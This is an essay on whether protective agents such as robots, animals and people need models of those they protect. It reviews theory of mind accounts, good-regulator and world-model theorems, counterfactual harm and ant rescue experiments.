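# Do embodied agents need models of other agents to protect them?

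## What counts as protection and what counts as a model

An embodied agent is anything that perceives and acts through a body, such as an ant, a child, a robot arm or a car that brakes by itself. Some of these agents intervene when another agent is about to come to harm. Researchers in robotics, animal behaviour, developmental psychology and the philosophy of mind have not settled whether an agent must represent the other agent to do this, or in how much detail. The evidence includes theorems about control, field observations of animals, experiments with children and trials of robots. Much of it seems contradictory because authors use "protect" and "model" in different senses.

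### Protective action

A protective action is an intervention that prevents or reduces harm to another agent, which is more than not causing harm. A robot arm that halts before it strikes a worker only limits its own effects on the worker, but it would protect the worker if it caught a falling beam. A car that brakes for a pedestrian is a borderline case, because the car itself is the danger. An agent can avoid causing harm by staying switched off, but it has to act to protect somebody, so it needs some source of information about when and how to act.

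Helping with a task differs from protection in another way. Someone who holds a door for a person carrying boxes makes it easier for that person to reach a goal they already have, and a helper who knows the goal knows most of what they need to know. Protection can conflict with the person's goal, because people sometimes walk contentedly towards things that will hurt them.

As a workable rule, an action counts as protective if the reduction of harm explains why it occurs, whether through the agent's motives, its evolutionary history or its designer's purpose. A cleaner who leaves a trolley across a doorway for her own convenience may save somebody from a fall, but she has not protected anybody, because the benefit is a by-product. Animal cases are harder to classify. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) discusses the rat that opens a trapped cage mate's door before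 it takes the chocolate within its reach. The rat may be responding to the other's distress, or it may want company, and experiments that removed the prospect of company have had conflicting results. The rule does not require the agent to feel anything. The paper gives the example of an anaesthetist who sees fear in a patient's face and calms the patient without feeling fear herself.

### Five levels of modelling

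A man looking at his phone is walking along an office corridor towards the lift. The door to the stairs is next to the lift. It is normally shut, and people lean against it while they wait. Today it is open, and the stairs behind it lead down. A protector, who could be a colleague or a robot, is close enough to intervene. The protector could use any of five kinds of information about the man, and each would let it do something different.

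The simplest protective mechanism is a cue-triggered response, in which a signal sets off an action without predicting what the person will do. For example, a gate at the top of the stairs might swing shut whenever a sensor registers something within two metres. If the gate takes one second to close, it stops anybody moving at less than two metres a second, which covers walking but not running. It also blocks an electrician who has work to do downstairs.

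A dynamics model represents how the man's position will change over time, but not why. If he is six metres from the edge and walks at 1.2 metres a second, he will reach it in five seconds. A robot that needs three seconds to roll into the doorway has two to spare. It can time its block to his path and leave alone a person whose path misses the door. It cannot foresee a change of direction that someone makes for a reason. Cuzzolin (2026) draws the same boundary in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, arguing that methods that predict trajectories by pattern recognition cannot explain the reasoning that produced the movement.

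Suppose the protector works out from the man's behaviour that he wants the lift. This is goal inference, and it lets the protector give a warning that serves the man's own purpose, such as "The other lift is already here." He turns round and is no longer in danger. The protector can also let the electrician through. But knowing only a person's goal can mislead the protector. If it assumes that people know their surroundings, it would expect a man who wants the lift to keep away from an open staircase, and would do nothing.

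The missing piece is his belief that the door is shut, which psychologists call a false belief because the observer knows it is wrong. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute such mental states to others and predict their behaviour from them. It lets the protector distinguish between two people with the same path and the same goal when only one has noticed the open door. Saying "That door's open" is useful only to the person who hasn't noticed.

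None of this determines what would harm him. If he is healthy, catching his arm might make him stumble, but if his bones are brittle, a hard grip could injure him as badly as a fall down the stairs. The stairs are no danger to the electrician, so restraint would only be a nuisance. A toddler heading for the stairs needs to be held back at once, even if the child wants to keep going.

The five levels are different kinds of information, and having one doesn't require having those below it. The gate's designer built in a view of harm (falling downstairs is bad) but nothing about goals or beliefs. Newen and colleagues similarly treat registering another's feelings, situation and mindset as separate dimensions of empathy. They criticise the "Russian doll" model of the primatologist Frans de Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston, in which each ability depends on a simpler one inside it. Their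 counterexample is people with psychopathy or narcissistic personality disorder, who can be very good at taking another's perspective.

The protector also has an advantage in the case of the two warnings. If an action depends on both a belief and a desire, producing a new action requires both, but preventing one requires removing only one of them. The man stops whether he hears that the door is open or that the other lift has come. In *How to Change a Mind*, Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024) tested whether people choose interventions accordingly. Participants watched cartoon stories about an animal with a favourite snack and a second-best one, then sided with one of two characters. One character always proposed changing both what the animal believed and what it wanted, and the other proposed changing only one of these. When the aim was to bring the animal to a new place, 80 adults chose the double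 intervention 89% of the time, compared with 53% when the aim was to make it leave its current place. Children aged eight to ten showed the same pattern (94% and 63%). Children aged five to seven did not (78% and 74%), although most children pass standard false-belief tests by about five.

Adults still chose the double intervention in half the preventive cases, but this need not be a mistake. Wu and colleagues point out that doing both is sensible when each step takes little effort and may fail. No animal in the stories was in danger, so the experiment tests how people choose interventions on a mind, not how they behave in an emergency. Still, the asymmetry means that a protector can succeed even if half of its model is wrong.

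### Necessary, sufficient, useful

It is easy to confuse the claims that a model is necessary, sufficient or useful for protection. A model is necessary in a given class of cases if no agent without it could protect another in those cases. One clear counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, but only for its own class. The gate keeps distracted walkers off a staircase without anyone inferring their goals, but this has no bearing on how to talk a frightened child down from a wall. A model is sufficient if any agent equipped with it will protect. It is useful if a protector does better with it than without it. The natural test of usefulness is an ablation, in which an experimenter removes one component of a system and measures what the system loses.

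*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) makes the most careful argument that models of other agents are necessary. It distinguishes a causal model of the mind, which represents how perceptions, beliefs and desires produce actions, from a predictive model, which only records which things tend to occur together. In one example, Harold believes that a Lebanese food truck is in the north car park, but it has moved to the south one. His friend Grace could predict his mistake from experience, because he always goes where he last saw the truck, but she needs a causal model to correct it. Harold uses the south door only when he thinks the truck is in the south, so his use of that door is an excellent predictor that he will go to the south car park. But if Grace urges him through it, he will still turn north once he is outside. She has to act on something that causes his belief,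 for instance by telling him to look out of the south window. Similarly, in the corridor example, people carrying toolboxes may never fall down the stairs, but giving the man a toolbox would not prevent his fall.

Ho and colleagues do not claim that every action on another person requires such a model. Habits, which they define as actions chosen because they have worked before, involve no prediction, and together with predictive models they suffice for many everyday problems. A causal model takes considerable computation, which is worthwhile when the situation or the goal is new. Their argument is also limited to interventions on minds. A robot in the doorway stops the man whatever he believes, and it can plan this with a causal model of bodies and doorways, not of beliefs. Much protection is physical in this way, so the argument for necessity, even if it is correct, applies to fewer cases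 than it first seems to.

The claim that a model of another agent is sufficient for protecting it is the weakest of the three. In an example from Ho and colleagues, Grace steers Harold with a white lie about free t-shirts, and they note that his moral judgment of her will depend on whether she meant to help him or to play a prank. Grace could use the same knowledge of Harold for either purpose. A protector also needs some motive or design that turns knowledge of a danger into a reason to act, and the physical means to act.

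A richer model of another agent can waste effort or even mislead. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024), a paper on language models that borrows from cognitive science, splits the use of theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether and how deeply to model the other agent's mind, and then reasoning correctly at that depth. Cooperating agents can often manage with very shallow modelling because they share norms or goals. Deeper modelling helps against an opponent, or with a toddler who waits until the parent looks away before making for the stairs, since the parent must then think about what the child thinks the parent can see. But it takes time and energy, and in a cooperative setting it can lead an agent to suspect harm where none is intended. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025) describes one practical answer, in which artificial agents infer only those mental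 states of a partner that they take to be critical for their own next action. For example, if the robot would block the doorway whatever the man believes, it has no reason to work out his beliefs.

Wagner and colleagues also point out that success at a task that does not require theory of mind cannot show that the agent used it. A rescue that a simple cue could have produced is therefore poor evidence that the agent used anything more than the cue.

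### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit model is a part of the system that someone built to hold information about another agent, or can identify as holding it. The robot's estimate of the man's position and speed is an example. An implicit model is information about another agent that an investigator can recover from a system's behaviour or internal states, even though no module was built to hold it.

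The gate shows how hard this second notion is to apply. Its two-metre range suits people who walk and fails with people who run, so in a sense the number carries information about human gait. But the number never changes with the person who approaches. If it still counts as a model, then every protector that works will have one, and models become necessary almost by definition. The same issue arises for the mathematical theorems on regulation. If it doesn't count, the gate is a counterexample to the claim that protection requires a model. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow (2012) considers the thin definition of an internal model as "simply a pattern of synaptic weights that happens to give the correct outputs". He finds the definition harmless but avoids the term because it tends to suggest more explanatory power than it has.

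Under a stricter standard, the protector must have information about the other agent that varies with that agent, and must use that information. The first condition holds if an experimenter can read the man's heading off a robot's internal states. To test the second, the experimenter has to disturb those states and see whether the rescue goes wrong.

### Theories of how minds understand other minds

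The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* objects that the phrase "theory of mind" seems to assume one particular account of the ability it names. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik defended that account, theory-theory, against its rivals in the early 1990s. On this view, people understand others through a tacit body of knowledge about minds, much as they have a rough physics of falling objects. *The practical other* (2018) gives the core principle of theory-theory, which is that an agent who wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about will perform that action. If theory-theory is right, protection that depends on beliefs should appear only once the protector has acquired the relevant piece of theory, and should then extend to people quite unlike the protector. *The practical other* also describes a rival account, teleology, in which the observer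 reasons from a desirable state of affairs and the means of reaching it. A protector who reasoned this way, purely from the facts of the corridor, would presumably do well until the man's beliefs differed from those facts.

Simulation theorists think the body of knowledge is mostly unnecessary. Alvin Goldman starts from the familiar idea of putting oneself in another's shoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the steps with a chess player guessing her opponent's move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, feeds them into her own decision-making, and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent. A protector that simulates others should do best with those who resemble it. A wheeled robot that can't climb stairs would poorly simulate a man who uses them daily. It would also have to keep its own knowledge that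 the door is open out of the simulation, or it would expect the man to stop.

Hesslow's simulation theory shares the name, but he presents it as a different idea. He proposes that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. The brain can start an action without carrying it out, and it can activate its sensory areas from within. A suppressed action can also call up the perceptions that would normally have followed it. Chains of these steps let an animal try out a course of action before taking it. Hesslow thinks the same mechanism is probably at work when people understand other minds, but his theory does not depend on that. In the corridor example, the theory suggests that a protector could foresee the fall and rehearse its own step into the doorway using only learned associations, without a separate theory of the man's mind. The roboticist Alan Winfield has applied a related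 idea in robots that simulate another agent's approach to a hazard before they move.

Inverse planning turns goal and belief attribution into a calculation. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, developed the framework, and the cognitive scientists Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum worked on it with him. As *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023) explains it, the observer has a forward model of how a roughly rational agent would act given certain beliefs and desires, and uses Bayes' rule to run it backwards from the action to its mental causes:

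P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the man is at first equally likely to be heading for the lift or the stairs, and he then veers round a bench in a way that is four times as probable if he is heading for the lift. The probability that he wants the lift rises from one half to four fifths. A protector that reasons this way should gain most where the movement is ambiguous and one more step is informative. Its weakness is that it assumes people plan rationally. Gershman, Gerstenberg, Baker and colleagues (2016) warned in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* that people often act from habit and that it would be a mistake always to interpret their behaviour as planned. For example, a man might lean on the same door every morning without thinking, and an observer who took his approach for a deliberate plan might conclude that he meant to go downstairs.

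Other theorists doubt that people's mental states are hidden and have to be inferred. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that people ordinarily perceive one another's intentions and emotions directly, in posture, gaze and movement. Cuzzolin reports a version of this idea under the name Perception Theory. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who work in the enactive approach to cognition, argue that social understanding lies more in the interaction between people than in either person's head. These views predict that a bystander sees the man's inattention in his bent head and steady pace, and steps in without attributing any belief to him. They also predict that the bystander will have trouble when contact is brief or when the man's body doesn't show his state of mind. For example, a man who thinks the door is shut may approach the lift in exactly the same way as one who knows it is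 open.

*Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind* (2021) calls theory-theory, simulation theory and the view that the brain has a dedicated module for understanding other minds too high-level and human-centred to apply directly to robots. Thirty years earlier, Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) had gone much further and proposed doing without a central store of representations. Brooks built mobile robots from parallel units that each connected perception to action and interacted little with one another. Jordanous (2020) describes the design as layers of reactive behaviour that operated independently. In a protector built this way, one layer might avoid obstacles and another might move towards any warm body near an edge, with no part of the machine representing the man or his future. The prediction is that enough such layers will protect people in ordinary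 surroundings, but will fail where the right action depends on something the sensors cannot detect, such as what the man believes about the door. Brooks's robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices, but the claim that robots of this design could also look after the people who work there is an extrapolation.

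## What mathematical results say about control without a model

Control theorists and mathematicians have tried to prove that an agent cannot control something without a model of it. Their theorems rarely mention people, but protection is a form of control, since the protector tries to keep another agent's state within safe limits. A general proof would therefore cover protection too. However, a person may not fit the theorem's assumptions, or the theorem may define "model" so loosely that a locked gate counts as one.

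### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind is the title of a paper by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their examples of regulators include an airport control tower, a hunter aiming at a pheasant and the brain. In each case, something disturbs a system, the regulator responds, and the system and the response together determine an outcome. For the hunter, the disturbances include the angle of the bird's flight and the wind, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

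Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves lower entropy. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same event with two actions that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by using one action more often and the other less, so it would not be optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each event, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

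The proof therefore covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others may do equally well without being models, and describe these as "unnecessarily complex". The larger problem is the proof's weak definition of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could assign the same action to every event. A gate that is always locked would then count as a model of everyone who approaches it. Wentworth calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

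Entropy is also an odd measure of protection, because it depends on how predictable the outcome is and not on whether it is good. If half the distracted people who approach an open staircase fall, the outcome has an entropy of one bit. A locked gate that prevents every fall reduces the entropy to zero, but the entropy would also be zero if everyone fell.

### Attributing beliefs to a gate

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a different notion of model to prove a version of the slogan that holds for every good regulator. The paper treats the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step the agent acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent updates its state. An observer chooses a good set, which contains the combined states of agent and environment that count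 as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of states that the system never leaves once it has entered. This condition is needed because a successful state can still lead to failure at the next step.

In a simplified version of the corridor example, the man is far from the stairs, near them or at the bottom of them. If he is far away, he next comes near. If he is near, he falls when the gate is open and turns back when it is shut. A sensor shuts the gate when he comes near and opens it when he goes away. The good set contains every combination in which he hasn't fallen, including an open gate with the man near it. That combination leads to a fall, so it can't belong to a regulating set. The other two combinations that occur, "open and far" and "shut and near", lead only to each other, so together they form a regulating set.

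Virgo and colleagues then ask which environment states the regulating set R pairs with each agent state x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The answer is "far" for the open gate and "near" for the shut gate. An observer can interpret these answers as the gate's beliefs about the man. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs obtained this way always update consistently with the sensor readings. Their main theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as holding such beliefs and acting so that its goal stays satisfied according to them.

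A locked gate has only one state, which the regulating set pairs with both "far" and "near". The belief attributed to the gate is therefore always that the man is somewhere in the corridor. Virgo and colleagues make the same point with a doorstop, whose model they call trivial, and contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs change as clues rule out suspects.

The theorem is sound, but it barely constrains how to build a protector. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model, and they stress that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. The gate with a sensor has a less trivial model than the locked gate, but that model contains only the cue that somebody is near. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems that stay in the good set forever, whereas real protectors sometimes fail.

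### The internal model principle

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarises a more demanding result from engineering. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. The classical proof applies to linear systems whose rules don't change over time, and extending it to nonlinear systems requires further conditions.

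If a person's hand tremor is a regular oscillation at five cycles a second and the linear conditions hold, a steadying device that removes it completely must have a controller containing an oscillator of the same frequency. This oscillator is a real dynamics model, unlike the locked gate's, but it contains no information about what the hand is reaching for. The principle also concerns only perfect cancellation, and a heavy spoon can reduce a tremor without any oscillator.

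The principle also assumes that the source of the disturbance isn't affected by the controller. In the general version that Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, the environment runs by itself, with no input from the controller or the thing it controls. A tremor may come close to this, but a person who feels the device and pushes back doesn't. Baltieri and colleagues consider another of the assumptions hard to motivate. They also show that a model can be trivial, because the modelled part of a system may not be coupled to the rest, and knowing about it then reveals nothing about the rest. The philosopher Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, goes further and argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define an internal model so loosely that they give no evidence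 that agents need one.

Ruffini's own theorem replaces the copy with shared information. He records what happens with the regulator on and with it off, and defines Δ as the number of bits by which the first record's shortest description is shorter than the second's. Any particular pairing of world and regulator that would explain the first record has a probability at most proportional to 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits of information the two share. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit. So if short programs are more likely than long ones to begin with, a regulator that makes a complicated world orderly probably carries information about that world. A regulator without a model is improbable but still possible. A locked gate may prevent very many kinds of accidents, yet it can share no more information with the world than its own short description contains.

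### What general agents must know

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition function, P_ss′(a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A locked gate has no model in this sense. They ask whether an agent that is good at many tasks must have one, even if nobody built it in. Their question directly challenges Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour does not require representations.

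They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent sees its state completely. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent follows a deterministic policy and can take on goals made of sub-goals in sequence, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most:

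|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √( 2 P_ss′(a) (1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might be able to call out to a man near the stairs, who then stops with some fixed probability. The robot must choose between the goal that he stops at most k times in the next 25 calls and the goal that he stops more than k times. If he typically stops about 18 times in 25, a competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. The value of k at which it switches shows how often he stops. A robot that makes these choices well has information about his behaviour in its policy, even if its designers did not intend it to.

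This model is implicit in the policy, and the theorem does not show that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues also tested their method for recovering the model on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

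Their Theorem 2 concerns myopic agents, whose goals must be reached immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its policy, so it does not need to learn a world model. Much protection is myopic in this sense. To stop the man at the edge, a robot only has to know that blocking the doorway works better than its other options, not how likely each is to work. Emergency braking and ants' rescue of trapped nestmates may be other examples, although whether a given rescue is a single step is an empirical question.

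A dedicated protector may also fall outside Theorem 1 because it has only one job. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that policies optimal for a single reward don't contain full information about the environment. A machine that only keeps people off a staircase is closer to this case than to the general agent of Theorem 1. The argument that a model is necessary is stronger for a household robot that has to protect people while doing many other things.

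### Rare and permanent harm

Theorem 1 is least informative about rare events such as falls, which matter most for protection. Take an agent that handles goals up to depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.2. For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. For a transition with a probability of 1%, it is at most about 0.022, which is more than twice the probability itself. The guarantee is therefore compatible with an agent that behaves as if the event never happens. If 200 people use the corridor every day and each has a 1% chance of falling, such an agent would ignore an average of two falls a day.

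The bound is below the event's own probability P only when n − 1 is greater than 2(1 − P)/(P(1 − δ)). With the same failure rate, a 1% event requires goals of depth 249, and a one-in-a-million event requires a depth of about 2.5 million. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that there can be low-probability transitions an agent does not have to learn. The agent may learn them anyway, but its general competence doesn't guarantee that it will.

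Going deeper may not be possible either. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a non-optimal agent that follows a deterministic rule and considers only the current state can't keep a fixed failure rate over all goals as their depth grows without limit. Shortfalls compound: an agent that manages 90% of the best possible success rate on one difficult step manages only about 12% on a goal that requires twenty such steps. Lu and colleagues therefore examine transitions one at a time, using goals that isolate each of them, and their bound on the error is:

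|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

This suits protection better because a tester could ask only about the few transitions a rescue depends on, such as whether a person falls when a robot lets go of their arm. An agent can be completely wrong about everything else and still succeed. However, the test requires the true probability as an input, so the tester must already know how likely the person is to fall if the robot lets go.

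The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is more troubling because it rules out death and permanent injury, which nobody can reverse. An agent could learn about a stumble that a person recovers from by causing it repeatedly, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover environments where a person can die. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the same kind of assumption for fully observed environments.

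### Randomness and hidden states

Theorem 1 also requires a deterministic agent that sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both requirements, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half, the method breaks down because the agent can toss a coin between the two goals and reveal nothing. The price of allowing randomness is a looser bound, as these values for depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.2 show:

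| Result | Agents covered | Maximum error for a 50% event | Maximum error for a 1% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | deterministic | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| Lu and colleagues | deterministic, for each transition that passes the test | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| Cifuentes | random choices allowed | 0.21 | 0.094 |

Cifuentes's proof implies that even an agent that sees almost nothing must know the world, which seems paradoxical. He explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true state of the environment, and that an agent can reach them by choosing sensibly at the start and then moving at random, so it may achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, it would not need to know the underlying world. For example, a robot instructed to keep a fall sensor silent could do so without knowing anything about falls, whereas the instruction "nobody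 falls" refers to the true state of the world. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, as a rescuer usually does.

Nayebi weakens a different assumption by requiring an agent to do well only on average over a set of tests, not on every goal. This is more realistic, and it still allows the transition function to be approximately recovered in fully observed environments. But the recovered model is also accurate only on average, so its error can still be large on a transition that injures someone.

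### When the environment contains another person

None of these results treats other agents separately. A person in the corridor is simply part of the environment, and what they do enters the transition function as an average over their possible reactions:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s, a) T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is what the person does, π is how likely they are to do it, and T is the physical result. Suppose a man stops 70% of the time when the robot calls out. He may stop because he believes the warning or because the noise annoys him. The transition probability is the same in both cases, so an agent that satisfies Theorem 1 needs that probability but not his reason for stopping. In terms of the five levels, the theorem requires a dynamics model of the other person, which need not include goals or beliefs.

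This argument works only while its assumptions hold, and people can break them. Suppose half of those who approach are electricians who never stop when called, and half are distracted walkers who always do. If the robot can't tell them apart, its first call works half the time. But if the first call fails, the second will too, because the person must be an electrician. The chance that a call works therefore depends on what happened earlier, not just on what the robot can currently see. People also learn. Someone who has heard three false alarms may stop listening, so the probabilities change over time. Adding the person's goals and memory to the state would solve both problems in theory, but the robot can't observe either directly.

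*MetaMind* (2026), which proposes a world model for settings with several agents, describes the same difficulties and adds that different combinations of agents and actions can explain the same observed change. It concludes that reliable prediction in such settings requires inference about hidden goals and beliefs. This is an engineering argument, and a general theorem for several agents still seems to be missing. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), a formal study published in August, mentions agents that consider other agents only as a possible extension. One of its results suggests that modelling a person might be easier than it sounds. An agent can need an infinite model of a system to prepare for every possible situation, but only a finite model of the same system to cover the situations that the agent and its environment actually produce together.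 Similarly, a protector might need to know only how a man behaves on his way to the lift.

Of these theorems, Nayebi's result on memory comes closest to requiring a model of beliefs. It concerns two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite predictions. In both, the man is walking towards the lift with his head down, but in one he glanced at the open door a moment ago. Suppose that, if the robot does nothing, he has a 10% chance of falling if he saw the door and a 90% chance if he didn't. The robot must bet on whether he will fall. If it remembers the glance, it can choose the bet that wins 90% of the time in each history. If its memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it must bet the same way in both. Its chance of winning is then the best possible in one history and 89% lower in the other, an average shortfall of about 44%. Randomising the bet doesn't reduce this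 average. To predict well, the robot must therefore store something that varies with whether he has seen the door.

That something could be much simpler than a belief, such as a record of the glance and a learned link between glances and falls. As Ho and colleagues' example of Harold and the food truck showed, an agent with this kind of predictive model may still not know how to change a person's mind. The requirement also disappears if the agent can do its task without making the distinction. For example, a robot that blocks the doorway for everyone never has to bet on who will fall. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if its goals never test the difference.

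### Counterfactual harm

A perfect transition function gives the probability of each outcome under each action, but not what would have happened to the same person if the protector had acted differently. Nayebi proves that, in general, those probabilities do not determine what would have happened. A common definition of harm compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise, so under that definition even a perfect transition function can leave open whether an action harmed someone.

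Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome that a default action, such as doing nothing, would have produced for the same person. If the default would have been better, the difference is the harm. If it would have been worse, the harm is zero:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(outcome under default) − U(actual outcome))

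U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Their example is a choice between two treatments. Half of all untreated patients die. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a doctor who counts only survivors has no reason to prefer either. But treatment A kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Treatment B kills ten such patients in every hundred treated, if its deaths are unrelated to who would have survived untreated.

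That "if" illustrates Nayebi's point. The survival rates alone are consistent with anywhere from zero to twenty such deaths in every hundred patients. The figure would be zero if everyone who died on treatment B would have died anyway. Even a perfect trial of each treatment would not reveal the true figure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. An agent also needs causal assumptions about why some patients survive and others don't.

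Richens, Beard and Thompson also prove that agents that can't reason counterfactually will choose harmful actions after certain changes in the distribution of outcomes. Suppose the disease in the example becomes slightly more dangerous, so that only 45% of untreated patients survive. Treatment A now saves 78% and treatment B still saves 80%, so the doctor who counts survivors gives everyone treatment B. Two more patients in every hundred survive than with treatment A, but nine of the twenty who die would have lived without treatment.

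This doctor is not obviously wrong. Someone who cares only about how many people live will accept the nine deaths to save a larger number, and will regard a special aversion to causing harm as a prejudice that leads to more deaths. The definition can't settle this disagreement.

The choice of default raises another difficulty, especially for protectors. A lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown does harm if her default is to attempt a rescue, but not if it is to stay in her chair. The calculation therefore depends on a prior judgment about what she owes the swimmer, which data cannot supply. Philosophers also object to counterfactual definitions of harm because of cases of pre-emption. Suppose a robot knocks a man down the stairs a second before he would have fallen down them anyway, with the same injuries. He is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing, so by this definition the robot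 did him no harm, although most people would say that it hurt him.

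## Rescue and warning in ants, rodents and wild primates

The theorems about world models do not cover agents that have one fixed job or whose task ends in a single step. A rescuing ant may be such an agent. Workers of some species dig out trapped nestmates, pull at their legs or carry them home, often at some risk to themselves. Jaimes-Nino, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants*, count 25 species known to do this. Rats and mice also appear to rescue companions, and wild chimpanzees call when they come across a snake. Observers can easily read concern or understanding into such behaviour, so researchers have mostly tried to rule out simpler explanations.

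### Ants that bite the snare

Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009) ran the first controlled experiment on ant rescue, reported in *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*. They tied an ant by the waist to a small disc of filter paper with nylon thread and hid the disc under sand, so that only the front of the ant's body stuck out. Five ants from one colony then had seven minutes with the captive. The experimenters varied what was in the snare and ran nine tests of each kind, 54 in all.

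| In the snare | Response of the five ants |
|---|---|
| An active nestmate | Rescue behaviour in all nine tests |
| An ant from another colony of the same species | Aggression, no rescue |
| An ant of another species | Aggression, no rescue |
| A cricket larva | Aggression, no rescue |
| A nestmate motionless from chilling | No response |
| Nothing | No response |

Only one to three of the five ants took part in each rescue. They dug, carried sand up to two centimetres away and pulled at the captive's legs. Once they exposed the thread, they bit it. Nowbahari and her colleagues thought that a chemical call for help could directly trigger the digging and pulling, but they did not see how it could direct an ant to bite the thread. They concluded that the rescuers somehow recognised what was holding their nestmate.

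If they were right, the ants had information about which object was holding the captive in place. That would be more than a cue and close to a dynamics model, though it would include nothing about the captive's goals or beliefs. But the thread was also the only foreign object on the captive's body, so an ant that simply removed foreign objects from struggling nestmates would have bitten it too.

Szczuka, Sochacka-Marlowe and colleagues (2024), in *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, used a decoy to separate these explanations. They tied red wood ants down with a wire loop round the waist and put a similar loop, which held nothing, on one hind leg as the decoy. In 30 twenty-minute tests with five potential rescuers each, 53 of the 150 ants attempted a rescue, and 36 of these bit or pulled at a loop. Twelve targeted only the real snare, twelve only the decoy, and twelve both. The ants did not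 reach the real snare sooner than the decoy, return to it more often or spend longer on it. Ten of the twelve that tried both kept switching between them, one as many as 21 times.

Red wood ants are known to bite small moving things, so the leg's twitching might have drawn ants to the decoy and hidden a preference for the snare. Szczuka and her colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the bites that began while the leg was moving, and still found no preference. They think it likely that the ants were mainly cleaning their nestmate. Ants routinely groom fungal spores, parasites and dirt off one another, and 22 of the 24 ants that bit the real snare had first worked on the captive's body. The ants tested in 2009 ignored an empty snare, but this is consistent with cleaning, because an ant may ignore a thread on the sand and still remove it from a nestmate.

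The decoy experiment has its own weaknesses. The leg loop stuck out further and may have been easier to find. No ant could bite through the wire, so some may have tried the correct loop, failed and moved on. An animal can also tell two things apart without treating them differently. Finally, the species was different from the one in the 2009 experiment. The decoy experiment therefore removes the best reason for thinking that ants can identify a restraint, but it doesn't prove that they cannot.

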